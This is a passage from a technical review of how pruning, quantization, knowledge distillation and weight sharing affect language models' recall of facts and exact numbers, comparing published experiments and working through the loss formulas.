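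Both methods preserve the layer's outputs only on the sample, usually 128 passages of web text, so both may delete weights that matter only for a rare fact. SparseGPT's adjustments might even harm recall of such a fact, because they rely on correlations that hold in the sample. This is an inference, but *UniComp* shows that the choice of sample can matter a great deal. It replaced the web text with mathematics problems and school science questions, and the scores of a half-pruned Llama 3.1 8B rose from 37% to 55% on word problems and from 48% to 57% on MMLU, though Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score hardly changed. A sample full of dates and doses might protect exact numbers in the same way, but none of these studies tried one.

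The original results suggested that pruning does little harm to large models. Frantar and Alistarh removed 50–60% of the weights of OPT-175B with little change in perplexity. Sun and colleagues used the Wanda pruning method to remove half the weights of LLaMA models. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2% for the 7B model, but only from 67.0% to 66.7% for the 65B model.

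### Recall with and without the answer in the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how well pruned models recall facts from their weights with how well they use information in the prompt. They used SparseGPT to prune OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, raising the sparsity in steps of 10 percentage points. They then asked questions that differed in where the model could find the answer, and counted only exact matches as correct. For each set of questions, they looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the original, so a model that began at 60% would have to stay at or above 57%.

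| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | weights or prompt | 50% |
| Natural Questions, with passage | weights or prompt | 60% |
| DisentQA, with a passage that contradicts the facts | prompt | 70% |
| Sorting sets of numbers by a rule shown in 32 examples | prompt | 60–70% |

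The passages in DisentQA support an invented answer, and the model has to give that answer rather than the true one, so a pruned model can't do well by remembering the true answer. But forgetting can help, because a model with weaker memories has less to override. OPT-30B's accuracy on this task rose by 9.7% after pruning, which would fit that explanation, though Jin and colleagues did not test it. The comparison between TriviaQA with and without a passage is therefore better evidence than the 70% figure.

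The gap is also smaller in some of their other experiments. With Wanda instead of SparseGPT, the limits were 30% without a passage and 40% with one. For two versions of another model, Pythia-12B, they were 20% without a passage and 30% with one. These gaps are only one step of the scale, but recall from the weights failed first in every case, and the sorting task held up to 50% sparsity in both.

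As in the biography experiments, the loss of facts barely showed in perplexity. LLaMA-13B's perplexity rose only from 6.6 to 6.8 at 30% sparsity, and to 7.8 at 50%.

Smaller, unpruned models showed the same pattern. The OPT models were all trained on the same amount of text, which removes a main weakness of Li's line. Closed-book accuracy fell by more than 5% from the 30B model to the 13B one, but with a passage, even the 6.7B model stayed within 5% of the largest. Jin and colleagues suggest that each independent fact needs its own share of the weights, whereas a single mechanism for using the prompt can serve every question. This agrees with the capacity measurements from invented biographies.

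This is a strong argument for giving a pruned model a document that contains the numbers when exact ones are needed. The result should carry over to numbers fairly well, since copying 1890 from a passage is much like copying a name. It is harder to say when a pruned model will start to forget years it has to recall without a document. Wang and Bagci found that compressed models lose rare answers first, so an average over trivia questions could stay within 5% even after the model has lost many obscure years.

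### Other experiments from 2023

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found a similar limit in Vicuna, a family of chatbots built on LLaMA. On FreebaseQA, which asks for short factual answers without giving options, several pruning methods kept accuracy within 5% of the original at 20–25% sparsity. None did so at 30–35%, and accuracy collapsed as sparsity rose further. With a relevant document in the prompt, the 7B model stayed within 5% up to about 40% sparsity and the 13B model up to about 50%.

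The pruned models often remained fluent when they got facts wrong. In one example, Vicuna-7B answered a factual question correctly before compression, but the versions with half their weights removed gave wrong facts or irrelevant replies.

Jaiswal and colleagues also tested pruned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell more gently than on FreebaseQA, which they attribute to the models selecting an answer instead of producing one. But the two sets also cover different subjects, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Within MMLU, accuracy fell more in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. That might be because questions in the humanities and social sciences depend more on remembered facts, but they didn't test this.

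In the same experiments, accuracy on FreebaseQA fell by 8–10% after 8-bit quantization, which later studies found almost harmless to factual recall. This is a reason for caution, since either Vicuna was unusually sensitive to compression or something in the setup made all the compressed models look worse.

Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *The Cost of Compression*, found a higher limit. They removed the smallest weights, without using any sample text, and saw little loss up to 30% sparsity and a rapid decline above 50%. Their evidence on facts comes from older BERT-type models with at most about 355 million parameters, which fill in a missing word, such as the city where a composer was born. They also tested two chatbots, but only with yes-or-no and two-option questions, so those results provide little evidence of whether such models can still produce a fact.

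This difference in tests may explain a disagreement about where facts are stored. Jin and colleagues found that pruning 60% of LLaMA-13B's feed-forward weights lowered trivia accuracy 14% further than pruning 60% of its attention weights. Namburi and colleagues also found that pruning feed-forward layers did more damage when BERT-type models filled in facts, but pruning attention layers did more damage when chatbots chose between two answers. Feed-forward pruning was therefore more harmful in both tests that required the model to produce a fact. The feed-forward layers also contain more weights, so pruning the same percentage of them removes more of the model.

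They also found that pruning just 20% of the final layer, which turns internal signals into token scores, made chatbots perform little better than always giving the most common answer. SparseGPT and Wanda normally don't prune this layer.

All of these models are at least three years old. Newer small models train on far more text per parameter. LLaMA-13B was trained on 77 tokens per parameter, while a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens gets almost 1,900. A model trained on more text per parameter probably has fewer weights to spare, which would make the 2023 limits too optimistic for current models, but none of these papers tests that directly.

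### What *UniComp* counts as knowledge

*UniComp* covers newer models and a much wider range of abilities. Its main experiments apply seven compression methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two are pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, which remove half the weights, either with no fixed pattern or in a 2:4 pattern. The 2:4 pattern removes two of every four neighboring weights, which lets some Nvidia chips run the model faster. The other five methods are three kinds of quantization and two that retrain a smaller model with the original as its teacher. More than 40 sets of questions and tasks test knowledge, reasoning, other languages, instruction following and reliability. The paper also reports speed, memory use and the resources needed for compression.

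*UniComp* divides the compressed model's score on each test by the original model's score, then averages these ratios for each ability. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 83.66% of its knowledge score and 40.15% of its reasoning score after Wanda removes half its weights.

The knowledge score is an average over five multiple-choice tests. For each question, software checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with half its weights removed by Wanda. The last column gives the ratio of the two scores after subtracting from each the score expected from random guessing. *UniComp* does not make this correction.

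| Test | Options | Original | Pruned | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 4 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 84% | 70% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 4 | 77.7% | 68.2% | 88% | 82% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a text) | 4 | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 2 | 80.7% | 76.0% | 94% | 85% |

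MMLU depends most on specific facts, and its score fell furthest. HellaSwag and PIQA mostly test common sense. One PIQA question, for example, asks whether adding water or soda turns an ice box into a cooler. The average of 83.66% therefore reflects general knowledge of the world more than recall of isolated facts, such as the year a bridge opened.

Guessing also raises the average. A model that picked every answer at random would still get a knowledge score of 43%. The model pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern gets 27.6% on MMLU, barely better than chance, yet *UniComp* reports that it retains 61% of its knowledge.

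Correcting for guessing also lowers the reasoning score, so a gap between knowledge and reasoning remains. Two of the three reasoning tests require written answers to mathematics problems, and the pruned model keeps about 25% of its original score on each. On the third, GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the score falls from 33% to 23%. That is no better than guessing, but without the correction it counts as keeping 70%. After subtracting guesses and counting GPQA as zero, the model keeps 72% of its score on the knowledge tests and 17% on the reasoning tests.

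### Choosing a year and producing one

A model can do much better with options because an approximate answer may be enough to rule out the wrong ones. Suppose a founding year falls somewhere in a range of 500 years, and a model has stored it only to within ten years either way. That leaves 21 candidates, so the model has stored log2(500/21), or about 4.6, of the roughly 9 bits needed to specify the year. If the options are 1650, 1760, 1890 and 1975, only one of them is among the candidates, and the model will answer correctly every time. If it has to write the year, it will be right about once in 21 tries.

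The next table extends this to other degrees of precision, assuming that the three wrong options are random years from the same range and that the model is equally likely to pick any option it can't rule out.

| What the model knows | Candidates | Bits stored | Correct with four options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact year | 1 | 9.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Within 1 year | 3 | 7.4 | 99% | 33% |
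| Within 10 years | 21 | 4.6 | 94% | 5% |
| Within 50 years | 101 | 2.3 | 74% | 1% |
| Only the 500-year range | 500 | 0 | 25% | 0.2% |

A model could lose half of its information about every year and still keep 94% of its score on the multiple-choice test, because the wrong options are random years. If they were 1885, 1888 and 1893, the model in the first example would do no better than chance. A test with closely spaced options could therefore detect much of the loss that a test with random options would miss.

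Names can show the same effect. A model that retains only that a composer was Italian can pick Florence from a list of four cities in different countries, but without the list it will often write Rome or Milan. The effect is stronger for numbers because there are usually more plausible candidates. A pruned model could therefore score well on multiple-choice questions if it kept rough dates but lost exact ones, though this doesn't show that pruned models actually lose facts this way.

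*UniComp* contains a small test of the explanation, in its discussion of misinformation. The same pruned Llama model answered 100 questions each from HotpotQA and SQuAD2, which have no answer options. Correct answers fell from 40 to 18 on HotpotQA and from 31 to 15 on SQuAD2, so the model kept 45% and 48% of its score. Those shares are close to the 43% of its above-guessing score that it kept on MMLU, and far below 83.66%.

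The category is called internal misinformation, which suggests that the model had to answer from its weights, but the paper does not state whether it was also given a passage. On a third set, AdversarialQA, the score fell only from 62 to 52. Those questions were written to be difficult for models even with a passage, so a starting score of 62 suggests that the model had one. HotpotQA also requires combining several facts, and with only 100 questions in each set, the shares could easily be off by 15 points. Still, the best available estimate is that this model keeps about half of its ability to supply a fact after half its weights are deleted.

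### What the format does not explain

Differences in answer format explain much of the apparent conflict in the evidence about facts. Jin and Jaiswal and their colleagues found early losses when models had to write an answer, and the one multiple-choice exam set that depends heavily on facts shows the same pattern after correcting for guessing. *UniComp*'s claim that facts stay largely intact does not hold for this Llama model. Its claim that reasoning suffers more may still be right, because the model kept even less of its score on mathematics, where it also had to write the answer.

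The 2023 experiments do not contradict that claim, because they compared recall with reading from the prompt, not with multi-step mathematics. All the results would fit an order in which pruning damages long calculations most, recall from the weights next, and copying from the prompt least. Merullo and colleagues found a similar order when they removed components of a model's weights.

Pruning can hurt mathematics more than factual recall even if each reasoning step is as robust as a fact, because a solution depends on several steps. If each step or fact independently has a 71% chance of surviving pruning, about 25% of four-step solutions survive, compared with 71% of facts.

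*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) reports the opposite result. It tested compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, on four sets of problems. The number of weights affected memorized knowledge more than reasoning, so the paper warns against pruning and distillation. The two papers used different models and different tests of reasoning, so it is still unclear whether factual recall or reasoning suffers more.

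Another explanation *UniComp* offers for its result is that developers have tuned compression methods on tests such as MMLU and ARC for years. If so, the methods may preserve whatever those tests measure, but this tuning would not specifically preserve the exact year of an obscure event.

The effect of pruning varies at least as much between models as between tests. Removing half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights with Wanda lowers its MMLU score only from 71.8% to 67.0%. It keeps 90% of its lead over guessing, while Llama 3.1 8B keeps 43%. Qwen2.5-7B also keeps 32 of 35 correct answers on HotpotQA and 23 of 35 on SQuAD2. Llama's 8B models also lost more facts than Qwen models of similar size under 4-bit quantization, which suggests that something in how Llama models store facts makes them easier to damage. Developers can't assume that a sparsity level safe for one model is safe for another.

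The studies also differ in how much they prune. Jin and colleagues found that damage starts at about 30%, while *UniComp*'s main results are all at 50%, so *UniComp* can't show whether light pruning spares facts. Its one experiment with less pruning removed under 10% of the weights, all from a single part of Llama 3.1 8B. Knowledge scores stayed at 93–97%, but reasoning fell to 10–21%, much lower than after deleting half of all the weights. More pruning should not give better results, so the low reasoning scores are more likely due to a difference in how the models were run than to the pruning.

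The unpruned scores raise a similar doubt. In *UniComp*, Llama 3.1 8B scores 61.4% on MMLU, slightly less than the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Lee and colleagues measured 66% for the 8B model even after 4-bit quantization. If the test in *UniComp* understated the unpruned model's ability, the reported shares of its score kept after pruning are unreliable too.

The pruned models described here were also not retrained, whereas developers who remove whole layers usually retrain the remaining model, using the original as its teacher.

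### Is pruning worth the lost facts?

In *UniComp*'s measurements, pruning saved no memory. The Llama model took up 15 gigabytes both before and after pruning, because the software stored the zeros like any other weights. A 4-bit version took up 5.4 gigabytes. The 2:4 pattern made the model about 70% faster but lowered its scores much more.

A better storage format could skip the zeros. It would need about one extra bit per weight to record which weights remain, so a model with 16-bit weights and 50% sparsity would average 0.5 × 16 + 1 = 9 bits per weight. At 30% sparsity, where closed-book recall begins to decline, the average would be 12.2 bits, which is 24% smaller. Quantizing the model to 8 bits saves about 50% and loses almost no facts in most tests.

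Pruning a large model also has no clear advantage over using a smaller one. Jaiswal and colleagues pruned Vicuna-13B until it had as many weights as Vicuna-7B. The pruned model scored 46.3% on MMLU with SparseGPT and 45.3% with Wanda, while the unpruned 7B model scored 46.7%. Pruning did slightly better in Sun and colleagues' tests of LLaMA, where the 65B model with half its weights removed averaged 66.7% and the unpruned 30B model averaged 65.4%. Neither comparison measures closed-book recall. Quantization has a better record against smaller models, since a large 4-bit model usually recalled more facts than a smaller unquantized one that needed as much memory.

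### Erased facts and facts out of reach

A pruned model that gives the wrong year may still hold some trace of the right one. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) compares two explanations for lost answers. Compression may have erased the knowledge, so that the model has to relearn it using extra weights. Or the knowledge may be displaced but still in the model, so that the usual question no longer retrieves it. The paper's experiments favor displacement.

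Whether a pruned model keeps its facts probably depends on how much of the model was removed. After mild damage from quantization, the right answer often remained among the model's top five candidates, and the same may be true after light pruning. At high sparsity, capacity limits suggest that some facts must be lost, at least in models that held nearly as many facts as they could before pruning.

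Briefly retraining a pruned model on text that never mentions the years in question could help tell the difference. If the model then recalls them, they were still in the weights. If it recalls them only after training on text that states them, pruning had probably erased them.

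## Small models trained by a larger teacher

Pruning and quantization start from a large model that has already learned facts, whereas a distilled student has to learn them during training, with guidance from its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports that distillation helps factual recall early in training but slows its improvement later, while reasoning improves throughout. The tests cover facts in general, not just numbers.

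### Two training stages and three teachers

The students were versions of OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The teachers were OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters that had gone through post-training. This is the last phase of development, which turns a model into a chat assistant.

He and colleagues tried distillation at two stages. In pre-training, the student started with random weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. In mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller collection of high-quality text, a student already trained on 4 trillion tokens was trained on another 60 billion. Both experiments used the same mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, forum answers, mathematics and instructions, so the text can't explain any difference between the stages.

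A setting called α divides the training between the text and the teacher:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × KL divergence from the teacher.

The student learns only from the text at α = 0 and only from the teacher's probabilities at α = 1. The recall tests were TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all require written answers. Six other test sets, mostly mathematics problems, tested reasoning.

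In pre-training, a moderate α improved both recall and reasoning with every teacher, as long as the loss used forward KL, the usual form of KL divergence. In mid-training, no setting beat ordinary training on recall. The table gives average scores in percent for mid-training with the 7B teacher and α = 0.5.

| | Factual recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Student before mid-training | 27.2 | 10.5 |
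| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 26.1 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 29.0 | 36.1 |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| 7B teacher | 41.5 | 55.5 |

Distillation with forward KL raised the student's recall by 1.8 points, while ordinary training raised it by 3.1. Ordinary training was significantly better than every alternative on TriviaQA, but the differences on the other two tests could be due to chance. The distilled student did better on multiple-choice exam questions. Pruned models showed the same split between choosing an answer and writing one.

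The 7B teacher scores 11 points higher on recall than the student trained without a teacher, and distillation widens the gap by only 1.3 points. Most of the gap between a distilled model and its teacher therefore probably comes from the distilled model's smaller size. The teacher's size made little difference to recall, since students of the 7B and 13B models both scored 29.0% with forward KL.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model family, SmolLM2, using a student with 360 million parameters and a teacher with 1.7 billion. The results were noisier but showed the same change between the two stages.

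### How strongly the teacher pulls

The slowdown follows from what each kind of training does to the correct token. A model computes a score z for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The student's probability for the correct token is p_S = e^z / Σe^z, where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training tries to raise ln p_S, which equals z − ln Σe^z. The slope of this expression with respect to z is

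1 − p_S.

This pull on the correct token's score is strong when the student gives the token a low probability, and it fades only as that probability approaches 1.

Forward KL instead tries to raise the sum of p_T × ln p_S over all tokens, where p_T is the teacher's probability. Raising z helps the correct token, which has a weight of p_T, and hurts all the others, which have a combined weight of 1 − p_T. The pull is p_T(1 − p_S) − (1 − p_T)p_S, which simplifies to

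p_T − p_S.

The teacher's probability has taken the place of 1. Mixing the two losses gives (1 − α)(1 − p_S) + α(p_T − p_S).

Suppose the text gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, the year is a single token, the student assigns it a probability of 0.02, and α is 0.5. The ordinary pull would be 0.98. If the teacher assigns the year a probability of 0.1, the mixed pull is 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53, or 54% of the ordinary pull. If the teacher assigns it 0.95, the mixed pull is 0.49 + 0.465 = 0.955, or 97%. The teacher therefore weakens the pull most on facts to which it assigns a low probability.

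The teacher can also pull against the correct year. If the student already gives that year a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the teacher's part of the pull is negative, and the total pull falls to 0.15, a quarter of the ordinary 0.6. With enough repetition the student can still learn the year, because the total pull reaches zero only at a probability of 0.55. With α = 1, the student's probability would stop at 0.1.

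These figures assume a temperature of 1, but He and colleagues trained at a temperature of 2, dividing every score by 2 before converting it into a probability. This flattens both models' probabilities. The formula in their appendix has the same form as the one above, except that the teacher's part uses the flattened probabilities and counts double. The result then depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the student gives 0.01 to each of 98 wrong tokens. A teacher that gives ten tokens 0.1 each produces 59% of the ordinary pull, while one that gives the correct token 0.95 and ten others 0.005 each produces 108%. A confident teacher can thus pull harder than the text alone, which may be part of the reason distillation helps recall in pre-training.

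The measured pull matched the formula. It fell to about half that of ordinary training for the facts on which the teacher's probabilities were most spread out.

### Why the stage matters

Distillation hurts recall only in mid-training, even though the teacher is unsure about some facts at every stage. To investigate why, He and colleagues sorted the recall questions into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer and followed an ordinarily trained student through pre-training. By the end, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the 7B teacher was surest and 5% in the group where the teacher was least sure.

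A new student has yet to learn the easy facts, and training on the teacher's predictions helps with those. In pre-training, distillation with forward KL beat ordinary training on the two groups of facts with the lowest entropy. A student that enters mid-training has already learned many of these facts. Most of the facts it still has to learn are in the groups where the teacher's signal is weakest, and those groups also showed the largest losses.

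Distilled models were compared with ordinarily trained ones within each group, so the general difficulty of learning obscure facts doesn't explain the losses. The larger teachers didn't simply lack the facts either, since the 7B model answered 76% of the TriviaQA questions.

Reasoning keeps improving because teachers' predictions are more certain on reasoning text. The next step of a calculation usually follows from the previous ones, whereas a web page can continue in many ways. In all three sizes of OLMo-2, predictions had lower entropy for a random token from mathematics or instructions than for a random token from other text 74–83% of the time. Four models from other families showed a similar difference.

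### Reverse KL and learning from one's own text

Reverse KL swaps the two models in the formula, so it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives 1931 a probability of 0.5 and 1930 and 1932 a probability of 0.25 each, while the student gives 1931 a probability of 1. Forward KL is infinite because the student gives zero probability to two years that have nonzero probability under the teacher, but reverse KL is only 1 bit. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore concentrate on one likely answer and drop the alternatives with little penalty.

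Reverse KL is also bad at introducing facts that are new to the student. Its pull on a token is

p_S × [ln(p_T / p_S) + R],

where R is the reverse KL divergence over all tokens. The factor p_S makes the pull tiny when the student gives the right answer almost no chance. At a probability of one in 10,000, it is normally well under 1% of the ordinary pull, even if the teacher is certain. In pre-training, reverse KL did worse than ordinary training on all five groups of facts.

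Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, usually with reverse KL as the loss. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests this method on artificial facts stored as random lookup tables and finds that it does not teach the student new facts. The reverse KL formula suggests one reason. If the student gives the correct year almost no probability, it rarely generates that year, so the high probability the teacher gives it has little effect.

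### Switch Distillation

He and colleagues propose Switch Distillation, which uses the teacher only for the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. Each training step ranks the tokens in the batch by the teacher's entropy. The student learns from the teacher through reverse KL on the 20% with the lowest entropy, and from the text through the ordinary loss on the other 80%. For example, the student would probably learn the result of 17 × 24 in a worked calculation from the teacher, and the opening year of an obscure bridge from the text.

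With the 7B teacher, this raised the reasoning score to 44.7%, compared with 26.1% for ordinary training. Recall reached 29.3%, a point below ordinary training and slightly above the other forms of distillation. Choosing the 20% at random instead of by entropy lowered reasoning by 6.5 points but recall by only 0.8, so choosing by entropy mainly helps reasoning.

Two variants look better when factual recall matters most. The standard method averages the loss separately over the two sets of tokens, which gives each distilled token about four times the weight of an ordinary one, even before the adjustment for temperature. Removing this extra weight raises recall by about a point, to the level of ordinary training, and keeps reasoning around 39%. The second variant replaces the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely token, and scores 30.6% on recall and 38.3% on reasoning. The differences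 in recall are small, but they show that the student can gain a good deal of reasoning without losing recall.

The recall gap mostly disappears after post-training, which used no teacher. The table shows average recall in percent before and after it.

| Mid-training method | 7B teacher, before | 7B teacher, after | 13B teacher, before | 13B teacher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no teacher) | 30.3 | 27.5 | 30.3 | 27.5 |
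| Forward KL | 29.0 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 28.4 |
| Reverse KL | 28.5 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Switch Distillation | 29.3 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 28.9 |

The gap closes during post-training because the ordinary student forgets more than the distilled ones, falling almost to the 27.2% it had before mid-training. Switch Distillation has the highest final average with each teacher, but it did not beat the next-best method by a statistically significant margin on any of the three recall tests. He and colleagues found that forgetting was worst during fine-tuning on example responses, so they lowered the learning rate at that stage, which made reasoning slightly weaker.

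### What students memorize word for word

Distilled students also memorize less text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text, then used it to teach the 1.4B version on the same passages. They trained another copy of the 1.4B model on the passages without a teacher. All the models were already pre-trained. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

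| Family | Small model, distilled | Small model, ordinary training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

The distilled Pythia model memorized less than half as much as the ordinary one, but it predicted new text slightly better. Near-matches also fell by about half, so the strict test doesn't fully explain the difference. In an early experiment closer to pre-training, a distilled 2.8B model memorized 0.06% of passages, compared with 0.27% for an ordinary one.

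The Pythia student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that its teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not. Of the 706 passages the student memorized, 676 were ones that both other models had also memorized. These passages were unusually easy to compress, as repetitive text is. Inheritance was more common in the Qwen-3 student, where 27% of the memorized passages came from the teacher alone.

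Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the difference between hard and soft targets. A hard target is the token in the text, with a probability of 1. Ordinary training pushes the student to become nearly certain of that token, even if the student is too small to have learned why it follows. A soft target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which can favor several tokens. A student that can't match the teacher exactly can then reduce its loss by spreading its own probability among them.

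To check this, they examined 696 passages that the teacher and the ordinary small model had memorized but the student had not. The ordinary model had much higher entropy than the teacher but still gave the exact text a high probability. The student also had high entropy, but it gave the text a lower probability.

These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it. The teacher was confident about these passages, and a confident teacher trains the student toward the correct token about as strongly as the text does. The temperature may account for part of the difference. Borkar and colleagues also used a temperature of 2, which lowers the teacher's 0.95 in the earlier example to a target of 0.58, and they found that higher temperatures reduced memorization further.

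Word-for-word memorization is a poor measure of how many facts a student model knows. Distillation cut memorization by more than half in this experiment, whereas the distilled students tested by He and colleagues scored 96% as high on recall as models trained the ordinary way. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the same contrast appeared after quantization.

There is also evidence that soft targets can pass on memorized information absent from the student's training data. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), small networks memorized random labels, and students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some examples learned something about the labels of examples they had not seen. A student language model might likewise pick up traces of a founding year that its training text never mentions. This would be an exception to the rule that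 a student learns only what appears in its text, but the experiments did not test factual recall in language models.

### Training on text the teacher has written

Some students are trained without the teacher's probabilities. If a company offers a model only through a chat service, other developers may see just its written answers. They can train a student on those answers with the ordinary loss, which is called hard distillation.

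Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate the next 206, always choosing the most likely token. The student trained on this text memorized 0.07% of the original passages, the same share as the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. But it inherited 50 passages that only the teacher had memorized, while the other student inherited 18. When the teacher reproduces a passage correctly, the student trains on the original text as a hard target.

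Hard distillation discards the teacher's uncertainty about an exact number. Suppose that, for the year a bridge opened, the teacher gives 1931 a probability of 0.4, 1930 a probability of 0.35 and 1932 a probability of 0.25. It outputs 1931 every time, and the student is trained to give that year a probability of 1. If the bridge opened in 1930, the student learns the error as firmly as it would learn the correct year. Sampling many answers at random from the teacher would preserve some of the uncertainty, because about a third of them would be 1930. This is an inference from the training method, since Borkar and colleagues did not examine wrong facts.

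### Inherited overconfidence

Soft targets preserve uncertainty only if the teacher's probabilities reflect it. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) tested an overconfident teacher on multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher gave its chosen answers an average probability of 74.5% but was right 44.7% of the time. A student trained on those probabilities had an average confidence of 48% and was right 26.6% of the time. A second student, trained on probabilities that a small added network computed from the teacher's internal signals, had an average confidence of 35.5% and was right 29.4% of the time. The teacher's internal signals therefore contained a better estimate of its reliability than its answer probabilities did.

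A teacher can also favor wrong answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had small Gemma and Qwen models write 16 answers to each question, then compared the penalties that distillation would give the right and wrong ones. The teacher favored a wrong answer over a correct one on 22–39% of questions for Gemma and 32–66% for Qwen. The highest figure came from a difficult set of knowledge questions, on which the largest Qwen teacher did worse than the smaller ones. The penalty adds up over a whole answer, so differences in length may explain some of these cases.

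Zhan and colleagues suggest that overconfidence begins in the teacher's post-training. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can also reward guessing, because a guess is sometimes correct and an admission of ignorance never is. The teacher learns to answer confidently, and distillation passes that style to a student that has stored fewer facts. The student then gives fluent wrong answers when expressing uncertainty would have been more accurate.

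The evidence for this last step is indirect because it comes from students of teachers that Zhan and colleagues deliberately altered to make them hard to learn from. One altered Gemma teacher still scored 79% on common-sense questions, but its student's score fell from 69% to 28%. This shows that a teacher's score is a poor predictor of how well it teaches. It doesn't show how often ordinary teachers pass on overconfidence, and the link to guessing is a hypothesis.

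A related experiment supports the idea that a student can copy a teacher's confidence without the knowledge behind it. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the teacher is the same model as the student but also sees extra information, such as a worked solution. With one version of the method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49%, while its stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. The gap narrowed, but the model remained highly confident even though about half its answers were wrong. A small student is in a similar position if its larger teacher has stored a year that it has not, though the experiment did not test that case.

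Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the student to report its own success rate. They had it answer each question several times and replaced the confidence statement in the training text with the fraction of correct answers. A student that gave the right founding year in three of eight attempts would learn to state a confidence of 38%. This brought Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the science questions down to 38%, about 12 points below its accuracy. Because a test of accuracy alone would miss these changes, Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that developers should also report whether a student still recognizes when it doesn't know.

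### Exact numbers

Neither He and colleagues nor Borkar and colleagues score numeric answers separately, and no other published distillation study seems to either. The recall tests include some questions about dates and quantities, so scoring existing student models on those questions separately would take little work.

This mechanism would probably hurt exact numbers more than most facts in mid-training. If a teacher can predict only roughly when a bridge opened, it spreads its probability over neighboring years, so it pulls the student weakly toward the right year and also toward the wrong ones. Suppose the text gives 1931, but the teacher gives 1931 a probability of 0.2 and 1930 a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1 and a teacher weight of α = 0.5, a student that fits the combined target exactly answers correctly, giving 1931 a probability of 0.6 and 1930 a probability of 0.2. Once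 α exceeds about 0.83, 1930 becomes the most likely answer. Strong distillation could therefore turn a teacher's imprecise predictions into near misses, but no experiment has tested this.

The figures of 67% and 5% may also not measure recall of exact numbers, because He and colleagues counted a fact as learned if the student's most likely first token matched the first token of a correct answer. If a model splits a year into several tokens, the first may give only the century or the decade, so a year could count as learned even if the student would get the remaining digits wrong.

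Splitting a year into several tokens could help Switch Distillation. The first digits are often easy to predict from context, so the student would learn them from the teacher. The last digits would more often be among the uncertain tokens, which the student learns from the text. A wrong digit in the text would then do more harm, because the teacher's predictions would no longer reduce its effect.

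## Models that reuse the same weights

Like a distilled student, a model with shared parameters has few weights, but it runs them several times for each token. The extra passes might help it recall a founding year if recall depends on how much the model computes, but they shouldn't help if recall depends on how much it stores.

### What sharing saves

A looped model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the start of the same block. Ouro 1.4B, the smaller of two models released with *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* in October 2025, stores 24 layers and runs them four times, so each token goes through 96 layers' worth of computation.

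The best-known early example is ALBERT, a 2019 language model that reused weights across its layers and also shrank the table that converts tokens into vectors.

Sharing weights saves no computation, and it can increase the memory needed for the cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) explains that each loop normally has its own cache, so the total size grows in proportion to the number of loops. Ouro can keep only the last loop's cache while generating an answer, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stays at about 79%. It still needs all four caches while processing the prompt.

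### Do extra loops store more facts?

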